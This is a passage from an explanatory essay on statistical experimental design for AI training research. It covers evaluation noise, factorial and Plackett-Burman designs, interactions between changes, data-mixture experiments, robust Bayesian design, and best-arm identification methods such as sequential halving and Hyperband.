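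**Smoother metrics.** Marking an answer right or wrong discards information about how close the model came. On a multiple-choice test, one can instead record the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Miller works through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking every question $K$ times multiplies the variance of the score by $(1+2/K)/3$, so asking twice removes a third of the variance and asking four times removes half. Recording the probability removes two thirds, the limit that repeated asking approaches as $K$ grows. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature (which makes answers less random) to reduce variance, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance.

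Heineman and colleagues made a similar change for tasks in which the model writes out its answer. They replaced accuracy with bits-per-byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the range of scores across a set of models divided by the noise between checkpoints. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on the grade-school math test GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP.

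By luck alone, 25 identical models would have a range of about 3.9 noise standard deviations, so a ratio of 1.2 or 2.0 is no sign of signal. If we count only checkpoint noise, a ratio of 7.0 corresponds to roughly 0.8 bits per result and a ratio of 41.8 to roughly 3.4 bits. The extra bits are about a slightly different quantity, though. A model can assign a higher probability to the correct answer without being able to produce it, and *Physics of Language Models* calls perplexity alone an unreliable indicator of capability.

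**More test questions.** Adding questions shrinks the question and answer terms in proportion to $1/n$ but doesn't affect training noise. If training noise made up 3 of the example's 4 units of variance, even an infinitely long test would only raise the information per run from 0.16 to 0.21 bits. Adding poor questions can also lower the signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues got a better ratio from 16 subtasks of the knowledge test MMLU than from the whole test. In 10 of the 20 subtasks with the lowest ratios, other researchers had found wrong labels on at least 5% of the questions.

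### A run returns more than a score

All these figures treat a run as a single score, but a run also produces a loss curve, a result for every test question, and the activations inside the network. On a test with 500 questions, the score can carry at most 9 bits, while the list of right and wrong answers can carry up to 500. The limit of 0.16 bits applies only to the score, so a better mind might learn more from the same run by examining the other data.

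Better statistics can already detect smaller differences between models using the same test questions. HumanEval is a programming test with 164 questions, and Wang calculates that an ordinary comparison of two typical models' scores can detect a difference only if it is at least 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers that minimum to between 2 and 4 points.

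Wang also analyzed two training runs on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. A comparison that ignored which model solved which question showed no meaningful difference between them. Comparing them question by question gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five neighboring checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Neither step required more training. But both reduced only evaluation noise, so the result indicates that these two models differ but doesn't show whether the better recipe would win again with new seeds.

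A thought experiment takes the objection much further. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and stop after about four million bits. The bits encode a picture from another universe. Humanity has ten years to study it before the next one arrives, and from a few such pictures works out how many dimensions that universe has and how things move in it. The senders think so slowly that they never suspect how much they have revealed. Humanity stands for an AI, and the senders stand for us. The story is meant to show that there is a limit to what one can learn from data, but that it may be far above anything people have achieved. On this view, a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

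The limit is that processing results can't add information about the benefits. The bound on value already relied on this rule, which is called the data-processing inequality. It holds for any conclusion that depends on the benefits only through the record of the runs. The thought experiment assumes this, and also that data uncorrelated with a quantity contain no information about it.

But its message is an unusually favorable case, because the flickers are unmistakable and everything in the pictures follows from a few simple laws. The record of a training run may be enormous, but most of it reflects the data and the seed and would look much the same without the change being tested.

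Suppose a mind could nonetheless read a change's true benefit exactly from one run. The best of 20 randomly chosen changes has an average benefit of 1.87, so this mind would need only 20 runs to match what the plain design gets from 2,000, a hundredth of the compute. With all 2,000 runs, it would do only 1.73 times as well as the plain design, because even a clairvoyant could do no better. Reading one change perfectly would also give only 0.009 bits about which of the 1,000 is best, since the benefits in this example are independent. A real record could be more useful if it also revealed something about other changes, such as why a whole family of them fails.

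The data-processing inequality is also incomplete for observers with limited time to think. A training run is a computation, so, numerical noise aside, an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the result from the code, the data and the seed, and would learn nothing from the run. Laboratories run experiments because they can't do this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that several odd consequences of information theory, including the rule that processing can't create information, come from assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, and shows that computation can create it. More thought about old records could therefore produce usable knowledge without a new run, and the inequality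 doesn't determine how much.

It is unknown how much a better reader of training runs could gain in practice, but a laboratory could measure part of it. It would train one recipe on many seeds, try to predict from the loss curves and activations how far each run's result fell above or below the recipe's average, and check the predictions on new seeds. The predictor would have to use features that the candidate changes don't affect, or correcting for its predictions would remove some of a change's benefit along with the noise. In the thousand-change example, a predictor that explained half of the noise variance would raise the information in a run from 0.16 to 0.29 bits. Reaching one bit per run would require explaining 92% of the noise variance.

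## Choose a fixed set of runs

The plain design gives each of the 1,000 changes two runs of its own. It is a fixed design because the laboratory chooses all 2,000 runs before seeing any result. Other fixed designs put several changes into the same run, or leave some changes untested so that the others get more runs. Both can beat the plain design in this example, and combining changes does so by a wide margin if they don't interfere with each other.

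### Several changes in one run

The idea goes back to a 1944 problem by the statistician Harold Hotelling about weighing objects on a two-pan balance. The balance shows the difference in weight between the pans, with an error of variance $\sigma^2$. Weighing eight objects one at a time gives an estimate of each weight with variance $\sigma^2$. Hotelling's design also uses eight weighings, but puts all eight objects on the balance every time, divided differently between the pans.

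University of Toronto's *An elegant design due to Hotelling* (2006) lists the arrangements. Object 1 is in the left pan for the first four weighings and in the right pan for the last four. Adding the first four readings, subtracting the last four and dividing by eight gives an estimate of its weight. Every other object shares a pan with object 1 in four weighings and sits opposite it in four, so its weight cancels out. The errors also average out, so the estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/8$. Weighing the objects separately would take 64 weighings to reach the same precision, according to Pronzato's *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008).

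A two-level factorial design does the same with changes that are either on or off. Trying every combination of 15 changes would take 32,768 runs, but in 1946 Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs that need only one more run than there are changes. TU Wien's *Plackett-Burman Design* shows how to test 15 changes in 16 runs. In the first run, changes 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12 are on and the rest are off. Each of the next 14 runs shifts the previous run's pattern along by one place, and in the last run everything is off.

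Each change is then on in eight runs and off in eight. Any other change is on in four of the first eight and four of the second eight, so it cancels when the laboratory compares the two averages. In units of the noise variance, each average has variance 1/8 and the difference between them has variance 1/4. Testing one change at a time would use one run for the baseline and one for each change. Each effect would then be the difference between two single results, with variance 2. The factorial design is eight times as precise with the same 16 runs. (If the baseline were already known, the gain would be fourfold.)

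No on/off design with $N$ runs can do better than a variance of $4/N$ for an effect when the same runs also have to establish the baseline. Suppose a change is on in a share $p$ of the runs. Even if the experimenter already knew the effects of all the other changes, the comparison would have variance

$$\frac{1}{pN}+\frac{1}{(1-p)N}=\frac{1}{Np(1-p)}$$

which is smallest at $p=1/2$, where it equals $4/N$. The factorial design reaches this limit for all 15 changes at once.

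Knowing the baseline barely lowers the limit on variance when there are many changes. Zhang (2026), in *The A-optimal design problem and the S-matrix conjecture*, proved that $n$ runs on $n$ changes can't bring the average variance below $4n/(n+1)^2$, which settled a conjecture from 1976. For 15 changes that is 0.234 instead of 0.25. The proof also covers changes applied at partial strength, so they can't beat this limit either. For settings that can move in both directions, such as a learning rate, comparing one step up with one step down doubles the difference to be measured and cuts the variance of a one-step effect to $1/N$. Mood (1946), in *On Hotelling's Weighing Problem*, found the same factor of four between balances with one pan and balances with two.

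Statisticians have several criteria for a good design. A design can be written as a table $X$ with one row per run, where each change is coded +1 when on and −1 when off. The precision of the estimated effects depends on the matrix $X^{\top}X$. An A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the estimates' variances. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $X^{\top}X$, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible effects. If the benefits and noise are normally distributed and the data from the runs outweigh the prior, a D-optimal design also comes close to maximizing the expected information gain.

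*Collaborative Optimal Design of Controlled Experiments with Subject Covariates* (2024) proves that the determinant is largest when every column is balanced and no two columns are correlated. Plackett-Burman designs meet both conditions. When the number of runs isn't a multiple of four, perfect balance is impossible, so people search by computer. *Finding D-optimal designs by randomised decomposition and switching* (Brent, 2011) reports new designs found this way for sizes as small as 26. Computer search also helps when some combinations can't run, because it can look for the largest determinant among those that can.

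### The thousand changes combined

Suppose the benefits in the thousand-change example add up. The laboratory can then use 2,000 factorial runs, with each change switched on in half of them. The noise variance is 4, so each estimated benefit has variance $4\times4/2000$, or 0.008, compared with 2 in the plain design. The reliability rises from 1/3 to 0.992, and the true benefit of the chosen change rises from 1.87 to 3.23, less than 1% below the 3.24 that perfect information would give.

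This one design decision captures nearly all of the possible factor of 1.73. The plain design would need 500 runs per change, or half a million in total, to match it. The performance multiplier is 1.73 and the compute multiplier is 250.

Each run has the same noise as before but a much stronger signal. With about 500 changes on, their total benefit has a variance of about 500 instead of 1, and the capacity formula gives 3.5 bits for the first run instead of 0.16. Later runs provide some of the same information as earlier ones, so the average over all 2,000 runs is 1.7 bits. The total is about 3,490 bits, compared with 293 for the plain design.

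A laboratory could match the plain design's 1.87 with about 340 combined runs. Because there would be fewer runs than changes, ordinary least squares would have no unique solution, but an experimenter could still use the prior to rank the candidates.

Factorial runs gain even more when the laboratory can adopt many changes. In the variant with a penalty of 1 per adopted change, they would achieve a net total of about 82, compared with just under 10 for the plain design and 83 for perfect information.

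### Interactions and failed runs

These figures depend on additivity, meaning that each change has the same effect whichever other changes are on. Two changes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The thousand changes form 499,500 pairs, so even tiny interactions can matter.

Suppose each pair of changes has an interaction that counts only when both are on, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A typical interaction is then a tenth the size of a typical benefit. The factorial design measures each change with about half the others on, so the estimate contains the change's own benefit plus half the sum of its 999 interactions. That extra part has variance 2.5, while the benefits have variance 1. The laboratory would learn very precisely how a change performs among 500 others, but would learn little about how it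 performs on the baseline. The benefit of its pick would fall to 1.7, slightly worse than with the plain design.

Smaller bundles avoid most of this. If each run contains 20 changes, each change still gets 40 runs, and the laboratory can arrange them so that no two changes meet more than once. The interactions then behave like a moderate amount of extra noise. Approximate benefits of the pick from 2,000 runs are:

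| Typical size of an interaction | 1 change per run | 20 changes per run | About 500 changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Bundles of 20 lose little whether or not the changes are additive. They also reduce the number of runs that diverge, meaning that training becomes unstable and produces no usable model. Suppose ten of the 1,000 changes each make any run diverge. A run with half of all changes on survives only if all ten are off, so about two runs in 2,000 would survive. With 20 changes per run, about 82% would.

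Small designs have the same weakness. If one of the 15 changes in the 16-run design is fatal, the laboratory loses the eight runs that include it, and the other eight can't separate the effects of the remaining 14 changes. When changes can't coexist, such as two different optimizers, the laboratory can make them alternative settings of one factor, so that no run contains both. Pronzato notes that the gain in the weighing problem shrinks if the measurement error grows with the total load on the balance, and this warning carries over to training.

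*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested improvements to language-model training separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute over an older type of network, but the combination achieved only 7.9-fold. That is about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale, where multipliers add. The gains therefore aren't simply additive on that scale. But if each change lost the same third of its gain, their ranking would stay the same, so the result doesn't show that combined runs would lead researchers to pick the wrong change.

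*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found much weaker interactions among the components of systems that look up documents before answering. The researchers planned a D-optimal design of 242 configurations and ran 167. They had decided in advance to treat the components as additive if interactions explained less than 5% of the variance, and the two estimates were 3.3% and 4.0%. A significance test still rejected the hypothesis of no interactions, but for choosing components, the size of the interactions matters more than whether they are exactly zero.

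### Checks on additivity

A laboratory can test whether benefits add up before it commits its budget. One way is a foldover design, which pairs each run with another in which every switch is reversed. Each pair contains every change exactly once, so if benefits add up, the sum of the two results should be the same for every pair, apart from noise with variance 8. Interactions with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the variance of these sums to about 1,260. Twenty pairs, or 2% of the budget, would be more than enough to detect that increase.

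The mirror images also keep the interaction between two changes out of the estimate for a third. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) describes half-designs that reach the minimum possible variances, so using mirror images needn't reduce precision. In the thousand-change example, 1,000 runs and their 1,000 mirror images fit the budget exactly.

Another check is to assign no change to some columns of the design. IUPAC's *Plackett−Burman design* calls these dummy factors and uses them to estimate how repeatable the measurements are. Dummies can't have real effects, so if their apparent effects are larger than repeated seeds would produce, interactions are the likely cause.

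The last check is to run the combination that the estimates predict to be best, and to run the leading changes alone on the baseline. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) did the first. It tested four components of a coding agent in eight of the 16 possible combinations, then added the predicted best combination because the eight didn't include it. It avoided adding or removing one component at a time because two components might help only together, and single-component tests wouldn't reveal that.

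### Combined runs in language-model training

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) applies a factorial design to pretraining small language models. The design has five on/off switches, and the core runs cover 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. Each switch's effect, estimated from all 32 runs, has a variance of 1/8 of the noise variance. Spreading the same runs over a baseline and five single-switch configurations would give about 3/8, so the factorial design is three times as precise. It also estimates all ten pairwise interactions with the same precision.

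It can do this because it is a resolution-V design, which keeps single effects and pairwise interactions all separate from one another. Each of them does blend with an interaction of three or four switches, which the researchers have to assume is small. A Plackett-Burman design is only resolution III, so pairwise interactions can distort its single effects. The agent study's eight combinations form a resolution-IV design, in which pairwise interactions blend with each other but not with single effects.

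Data mixtures are the more common case of combined testing. A laboratory can't add one data source while holding the shares of the others fixed, because the shares have to add up to 100%. RegMix, a method for choosing mixtures, trains 512 small models on different mixtures, so each run provides information about every source. It then fits a regression to the results to predict how untried mixtures will perform.

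*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) refitted RegMix's data using a model with a term for each of 17 sources and terms for pairs of sources. The fit kept 63 of the 136 possible pairwise terms, 51 of them negative. The web-text source pile_cc had only a moderate term of its own but took part in the four largest interactions, so judging sources by their individual terms alone would have misjudged its importance.

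*RegMix-D* (2026) got better results than RegMix with a quarter as many small runs (128), partly because it uses each run's whole loss curve instead of only the final loss. It also lets the mixture change during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a better design. *Olmix* (2026) studies how many small runs a given number of sources requires, and whether each run should include all the sources or only some. The second question is the same as the choice between bundles of 500 and bundles of 20.

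### Many ideas or many repeats

If combined runs aren't possible, the laboratory has to decide how many candidates to test and how often to repeat each. Since all the candidates are equally promising at the start, it could pick some at random and divide the 2,000 runs among them.

| Candidates tested | Runs each | True benefit of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.87 |
| 500 | 4 | 2.15 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.32 |
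| 100 | 20 | 2.29 |
| 50 | 40 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.83 |

Discarding 800 of the 1,000 ideas untested improves the result by 24%. The best of 200 normal draws is only 15% lower on average than the best of 1,000, while running each candidate five times as often more than doubles the reliability. Even someone who knew the best idea in advance would do only 1.40 times as well as this design. A researcher whose advantage over colleagues is testing fewer ideas more thoroughly could therefore look very skilled without being able to tell good ideas from bad ones.

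The advice reverses when a few ideas are far better than the rest. Suppose one idea in 500 has a benefit of 20 and all others have none. Two runs are enough to spot a breakthrough of that size, since the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 1.4. Testing all 1,000 ideas twice each finds at least one breakthrough 86% of the time, for an average benefit of 17.3. Testing 200 ideas ten times each finds one only 33% of the time, for an average benefit of 6.6.

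*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies this choice for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. In the paper's model, a firm has many ideas and a fixed number of users to test them on. It adopts every idea with a positive posterior mean, and the benefits add up. A distribution has fat tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The firm should test many ideas on few users each if the distribution of idea quality has very fat tails, and run a few large tests if the tails are thinner. Azevedo and colleagues applied the model to experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing and concluded that testing more ideas with smaller samples could make innovation there more productive.

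To calculate roughly where the dividing line lies, suppose the chance that an idea's benefit exceeds $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$. Suppose also that the average idea does slight harm, so the firm rejects any idea it hasn't tested.

- With a small amount of testing $n$, the noise in the result has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Only a result well above the noise can overturn the rejection, so the test pays off only for benefits larger than about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
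- The average gain from benefits above a level $t$ is proportional to $t^{1-\alpha}$. Putting in $t=\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ makes the value of the test proportional to $n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors.
- If $\alpha$ is below 3, the exponent is below 1. Returns then diminish from the start, and the firm does best to spread its tests thinly. If $\alpha$ is above 3, the first bit of testing is worth almost nothing, and the firm should concentrate on fewer ideas.

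This adds a condition to Radner and Stiglitz's argument that a little information is worth nothing at the margin. If the tails are fat enough, even a very weak test has value because it can detect a rare, very large effect.

When benefits have fat tails rather than a normal distribution, a very large result needs much less shrinking, because a real breakthrough becomes a more plausible explanation than extraordinary luck.

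Using the theory to choose the right plan requires knowing the distribution of benefits in AI research. Each of the Transformer components that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested separately gave less than a twofold gain. But these are well-known improvements, and the full distribution also includes unpublished ideas. A laboratory could estimate the tail of the distribution from its own past tests if it kept the results of the failures.

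### When the best runs depend on the answer

The factorial design is optimal whatever the true effects are, because the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, the best runs usually depend on the parameters the experimenter wants to estimate. This is true of curves that relate an AI model's loss to its size and of models of how a drug leaves the blood.

Pronzato gives an example of the second kind with four unknown parameters and eight blood samples over 12 hours. A conventional plan takes one sample at each of 5, 10, 30, 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720 minutes. The D-optimal plan takes two samples at each of 1, 10, 74 and 720 minutes, and estimates the parameters much more precisely. But the calculation assumed that the true parameter values were already known. The plan also provides no way to check whether the model is right, because it has only four distinct times for four parameters.

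The Bayesian solution to the first problem is to average over the prior and choose the design with the highest expected information gain. This is harder to compute than the definition suggests. The usual method, nested Monte Carlo, simulates $N$ possible outcomes of the experiment and, for each one, draws $M$ hypotheses from the prior to estimate that outcome's overall probability. A single design therefore takes $N\times M$ evaluations, and the estimate is biased for any finite $M$. Rainforth and colleagues give a mean squared error of the form $a/N+b/M^2$, so it is best to increase $M$ in proportion to the square root of $N$. Cutting the typical error tenfold then takes 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for ordinary simulation and for newer methods that remove the bias.

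Other shortcuts work because an experimenter only needs to know which design is best. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (Dinkel, Ana and colleagues, 2026) compares all designs on the same simulated hypotheses, reuses those hypotheses for the inner average, and drops designs as soon as they look inferior. *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali, 2015) maximizes a lower bound on expected information gain that can be estimated without bias, and uses it to choose five places to measure pollution at a contaminated site.

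This computation is unlikely to be the obstacle for an AI laboratory. It takes a long time when it involves a slow physical simulator, but a simple statistical model of training results takes almost no time to evaluate compared with a training run. The harder problem is that the statistical model may be wrong.

A wrong model does damage twice, because the experimenter uses it both to predict which runs will be informative and to interpret their results. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an imagined opponent then picks the least favorable reality within a set distance of the experimenter's model. The best reply is to choose designs by a more cautious measure of information and to update beliefs with

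$$p(\theta\mid y)\propto p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 (and has nothing to do with the tail exponent above). At $\alpha=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and lower values give the data less weight.

They tried this on two simulated problems in which the data were more erratic than the model assumed. In a linear regression, replacing random designs with optimal ones cut the error from 0.68 to 0.26 under the ordinary rule, and caution lowered it only to 0.25. In an A/B test, the optimal design hardly helped under the ordinary rule, lowering the error from 0.109 to 0.106. With $\alpha=0.115$, cautious updating lowered the error for random designs to 0.090, and choosing the design cautiously as well lowered it to 0.071. The ordinary posteriors were badly overconfident in both problems. But the experimenter has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing any data, and at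 very low values no design looks informative.

When noise is normal, using a power of $\alpha$ is the same as dividing the noise variance by $\alpha$, so a laboratory can choose $\alpha$ according to how far its noise estimate might be off. An estimate from five seeds may be too low by a factor of 2.9 in standard deviation, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.12. Suppose the laboratory in the thousand-change example estimated its noise as 2 from five seeds, but the true figure is 5.8. Its plan to test 200 candidates ten times each would then yield a benefit of 1.31, which is 21% less than the 1.67 it would get by testing 40 candidates 50 times each. If the estimate of 2 is right, testing 40 candidates yields 2.08, which is 10% less than the 2.32 from testing 200.

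## Let early results decide the later runs

In a fixed design, a change that does badly in its first run gets as many further runs as one that does well. An adaptive design can drop the change that did badly and give its remaining runs to the one that did well. The simplest version for the thousand-change example has two rounds. The laboratory runs each of the 1,000 changes once, then runs the 100 with the best results ten more times each, which uses all 2,000 runs.

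After one run the reliability is only 0.2, so a change's expected true benefit is a fifth of its measured benefit. The top 100 changes have an average measured benefit of 3.9 and an average true benefit of about 0.78. Their true benefits still vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.91, and ten more runs of each change reveal most of this variation. With all 11 results per change, the posterior means of the 100 changes have a standard deviation of about 0.75. The best of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the change with the highest posterior mean has an expected true benefit of about 2.67.

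The equal split gets 1.87 from the same number of runs, and perfect information would get 3.24. An equal split would need about 8,500 runs to match the two-round plan. A fairer comparison is with the best fixed design that tests one change per run, which gets 2.32 by testing only 200 changes. That kind of design would need about 6,700 runs to match the two-round plan, so adapting once reduces the runs needed by a factor of a little over three.

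The laboratory doesn't have to choose the cut-off carefully:

| Changes kept after round one | Further runs each | Approximate true benefit of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.76 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.55 |

A single run is so noisy that keeping only 100 changes discards the best one about 43% of the time. Other good changes usually survive, which limits the loss. Finding the best change with near certainty would take far more runs, and most of the theory is about that harder task.

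### The price of a guaranteed answer

Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is an arm, and each run is a pull that returns a noisy payout. In best-arm identification, the player's only goal is to name the best arm at the end, regardless of the payouts along the way.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) compares two versions of the task. With fixed confidence, the experimenter sets an acceptable error rate $\delta$ and tries to reach it in as few runs as possible, stopping when the evidence is strong enough. With a fixed budget, the number of runs is given and the experimenter tries to minimize the error rate. A laboratory with 2,000 runs has a fixed budget, but the theory is much more complete for fixed confidence.

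Its central result is a lower bound by Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. Let $\mu_a$ be the true benefit of change $a$, and let $\tau$ be the number of runs until the experimenter stops. For normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, any procedure that errs at most a share $\delta$ of the time, whatever the true benefits are, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\ \ge\ T^*\,(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta},\qquad \frac{1}{T^*}=\max_{w}\,\min_{\lambda}\,\sum_a w_a\frac{(\mu_a-\lambda_a)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

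Here $w_a$ is the share of runs that goes to change $a$, and $\lambda$ is any alternative set of benefits under which a different change would be best.

The proof uses a technique called change of measure, which here compares the laboratory with a hypothetical second one. The two are identical except that change 7, which is mediocre in the first, is slightly better than everything else in the second. A procedure with a 5% error rate must name change 7 at most 5% of the time in the first laboratory and at least 95% of the time in the second. Only the results of runs on change 7 can cause this difference, because all other results have the same distribution in both. If the gap between change 7 and the best change in the first laboratory is $\Delta$, each run on change 7 provides on average $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats of evidence about which laboratory this is. Moving from 5% to 95% takes at least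 2.65 nats, all of which must come from the runs because processing the results can't add evidence. So the procedure must run change 7 at least $2.65\times 2\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ times.

With the example's noise, that comes to 2.4 runs for a change with a gap of 3, 21 runs for a gap of 1 and 236 runs for a gap of 0.3. The same argument applies to every change, and the formula combines these arguments. The minimum over $\lambda$ selects the alternative that is hardest to rule out under a given division of the runs, and the maximum over $w$ selects the division under which the hardest alternative is easiest to rule out.

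The exact $T^*$ rarely has a simple expression. Garivier and Kaufmann show, however, that it always lies between one and two times

$$\sum_a \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_a^2}$$

where the best change counts as having the same gap as the runner-up. This is the form to remember: the runs needed grow with the sum of one over the squared gaps.

For a typical draw of the 1,000 benefits, the sum gives a minimum of roughly 3,600 runs at 95% confidence, so no procedure can guarantee finding the best change with the laboratory's 2,000. About three quarters of the 3,600 runs are used to rule out changes outside the top ten. The guarantee is strict because it has to hold for every possible set of benefits. An experimenter who trusts the prior can give up on a poor-looking change sooner.

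Garivier and Kaufmann also give a procedure, Track-and-Stop, that reaches the bound as $\delta$ approaches zero. After each run, it recalculates the best division of runs from the current estimates and moves towards it. Used alone, this rule can fail badly, because one unlucky early result may lead the experimenter to abandon a good candidate and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Track-and-Stop therefore also requires a minimum amount of testing for every candidate.

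### What is unsettled for fixed budgets

*Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) proves that an experimenter with a fixed budget of $T$ runs can't guarantee an error rate of about $e^{-T/H}$ without knowing $H$ in advance, where $H=\sum 1/\Delta_a^2$ is the same sum over all changes but the best. With $K$ candidates, every procedure has some problem on which its error rate is no better than about $e^{-T/(H\ln K)}$, apart from constants. The experimenter has to decide how quickly to discard candidates before knowing how hard the problem is, whereas with fixed confidence they can continue until the evidence suffices. The extra factor of $\ln K$ would be 6.9 for 1,000 candidates, but the constant in the theorem's exponent is 400, so the theorem establishes how the number of runs needed grows but is little help in estimating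 the actual number.

Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether $T^*$ has a counterpart for fixed budgets, meaning one formula that limits every procedure and that a single procedure attains on every problem. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, showed that such a formula would have to equal the performance of a static oracle, an imaginary experimenter who knows all the true benefits and chooses the best fixed division of runs for them, but must reach the verdict from the results alone. He also showed that no procedure can match this oracle on every problem when the noise is normal and there are at least $e^{80/3}$ (about 380 billion) candidates.

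This July, Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, brought that number down to three. For any procedure there is a problem on which it needs at least

$$1+\sum_{j=3}^{K}\frac{1}{(1+\sqrt{j-1})^2}$$

times as many runs as the oracle to make errors equally rare, when the budget is large. For 1,000 candidates this comes to 5.5. The problems in the proof are extreme, with benefits that differ by ever larger powers of a huge number, so a laboratory with ordinary candidates may lose much less than this. The result rules out a universally best procedure and leaves open which procedures are best for realistic sets of gaps.

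Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025) proved in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* that with three or more candidates and a large budget, simple designs that drop the weakest candidates between batches of runs beat an even split on every problem. Kaufmann and colleagues had shown that an even split is already optimal with only two candidates and equal normal noise, so the gain from adapting comes from being able to drop weak candidates.

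Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* how to turn any good fixed-confidence procedure into a fixed-budget one. They divide the budget into stages and run the procedure in each, starting with an extremely strict error target and relaxing it from stage to stage. If a stage's budget runs out before the procedure stops, they discard that run and go on to the next stage. They use the answer from the first stage that finishes. The budget needed is only logarithmic factors larger than with fixed confidence, consistent with Carpentier and Locatelli's result that some such factor is unavoidable.

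### Sequential halving and Hyperband

The two-round plan has a well-known generalization called sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It needs no estimate of the gaps or of the noise:

1. Divide the budget equally among $\log_2 K$ rounds, rounded up.
2. In each round, give every surviving candidate the same number of runs.
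3. Drop the half with the worst average results.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

Each round has half as many candidates as the one before, so each candidate gets twice as many runs. This makes the comparisons more precise as the remaining candidates become harder to tell apart.

With 1,000 candidates there are ten rounds, so the method needs 10,000 runs to test each candidate even once in the first round. The laboratory with 2,000 runs could start from 250 changes chosen at random. Its eight rounds would then test 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 changes, with 1, 2, 3, 7, 15, 31, 62 and 125 runs each. Even if it always found the best of the 250, its pick would be worth only 2.82 on average. The last two rounds use a quarter of the budget to separate finalists that are probably almost equally good. That makes sense if the goal is to identify the best candidate, but it is a poor use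 of runs for a laboratory that only wants a large benefit.

Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, analyzed sequential halving for this second aim, finding a candidate within some distance $\epsilon$ of the best. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of runs it needs is

$$\frac{1}{g(\epsilon/2)}\ \max_{i>g(\epsilon)}\ \frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap of the $i$-th best candidate and $g(\epsilon)$ counts the candidates within $\epsilon$ of the best. The division by $g(\epsilon/2)$ is what makes the task cheaper, because any one of the good candidates will do. For a family of problems in which the gaps grow as a power of the rank, the runs needed are proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ and don't depend on the number of candidates at all. Zhao and colleagues found that the best 150 captions in a *New Yorker* cartoon contest fit this pattern.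 Doubling the pool then doubles both the number of bad candidates to reject and the number of good ones that would be acceptable.

They also deal with budgets too small to test every candidate. Their method runs sequential halving on several random subsets of different sizes, called brackets, so nobody has to guess in advance how many candidates to include.

Hyperband, which Li and colleagues developed for choosing hyperparameters, uses brackets in a similar way. The resource it divides is usually the length of training, so a candidate that looks bad early never gets a full run. Suppose a full run takes 81 units of compute and each round keeps the best third:

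1. The most aggressive bracket starts 81 candidates for 1 unit each. It trains the best 27 to 3 units, the best 9 to 9 units, the best 3 to 27 units and the winner to the full 81.
2. The next brackets start with fewer candidates and more compute for each: 34 candidates at 3 units, 15 at 9 units and 8 at 27 units.
3. The most cautious bracket gives 5 candidates a full run from the start and drops nobody early.
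4. The experimenter adopts the best candidate from all five brackets.

Each bracket uses at most 405 units, the equivalent of five full runs. If early results are a good guide, the first bracket will probably find the winner, because it tests 16 times as many candidates as the last. The cautious bracket still provides a fair comparison if early results are misleading. Running all the brackets takes at most five times as many units as running only the right one, had it been known beforehand.

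### The gain depends on the gaps

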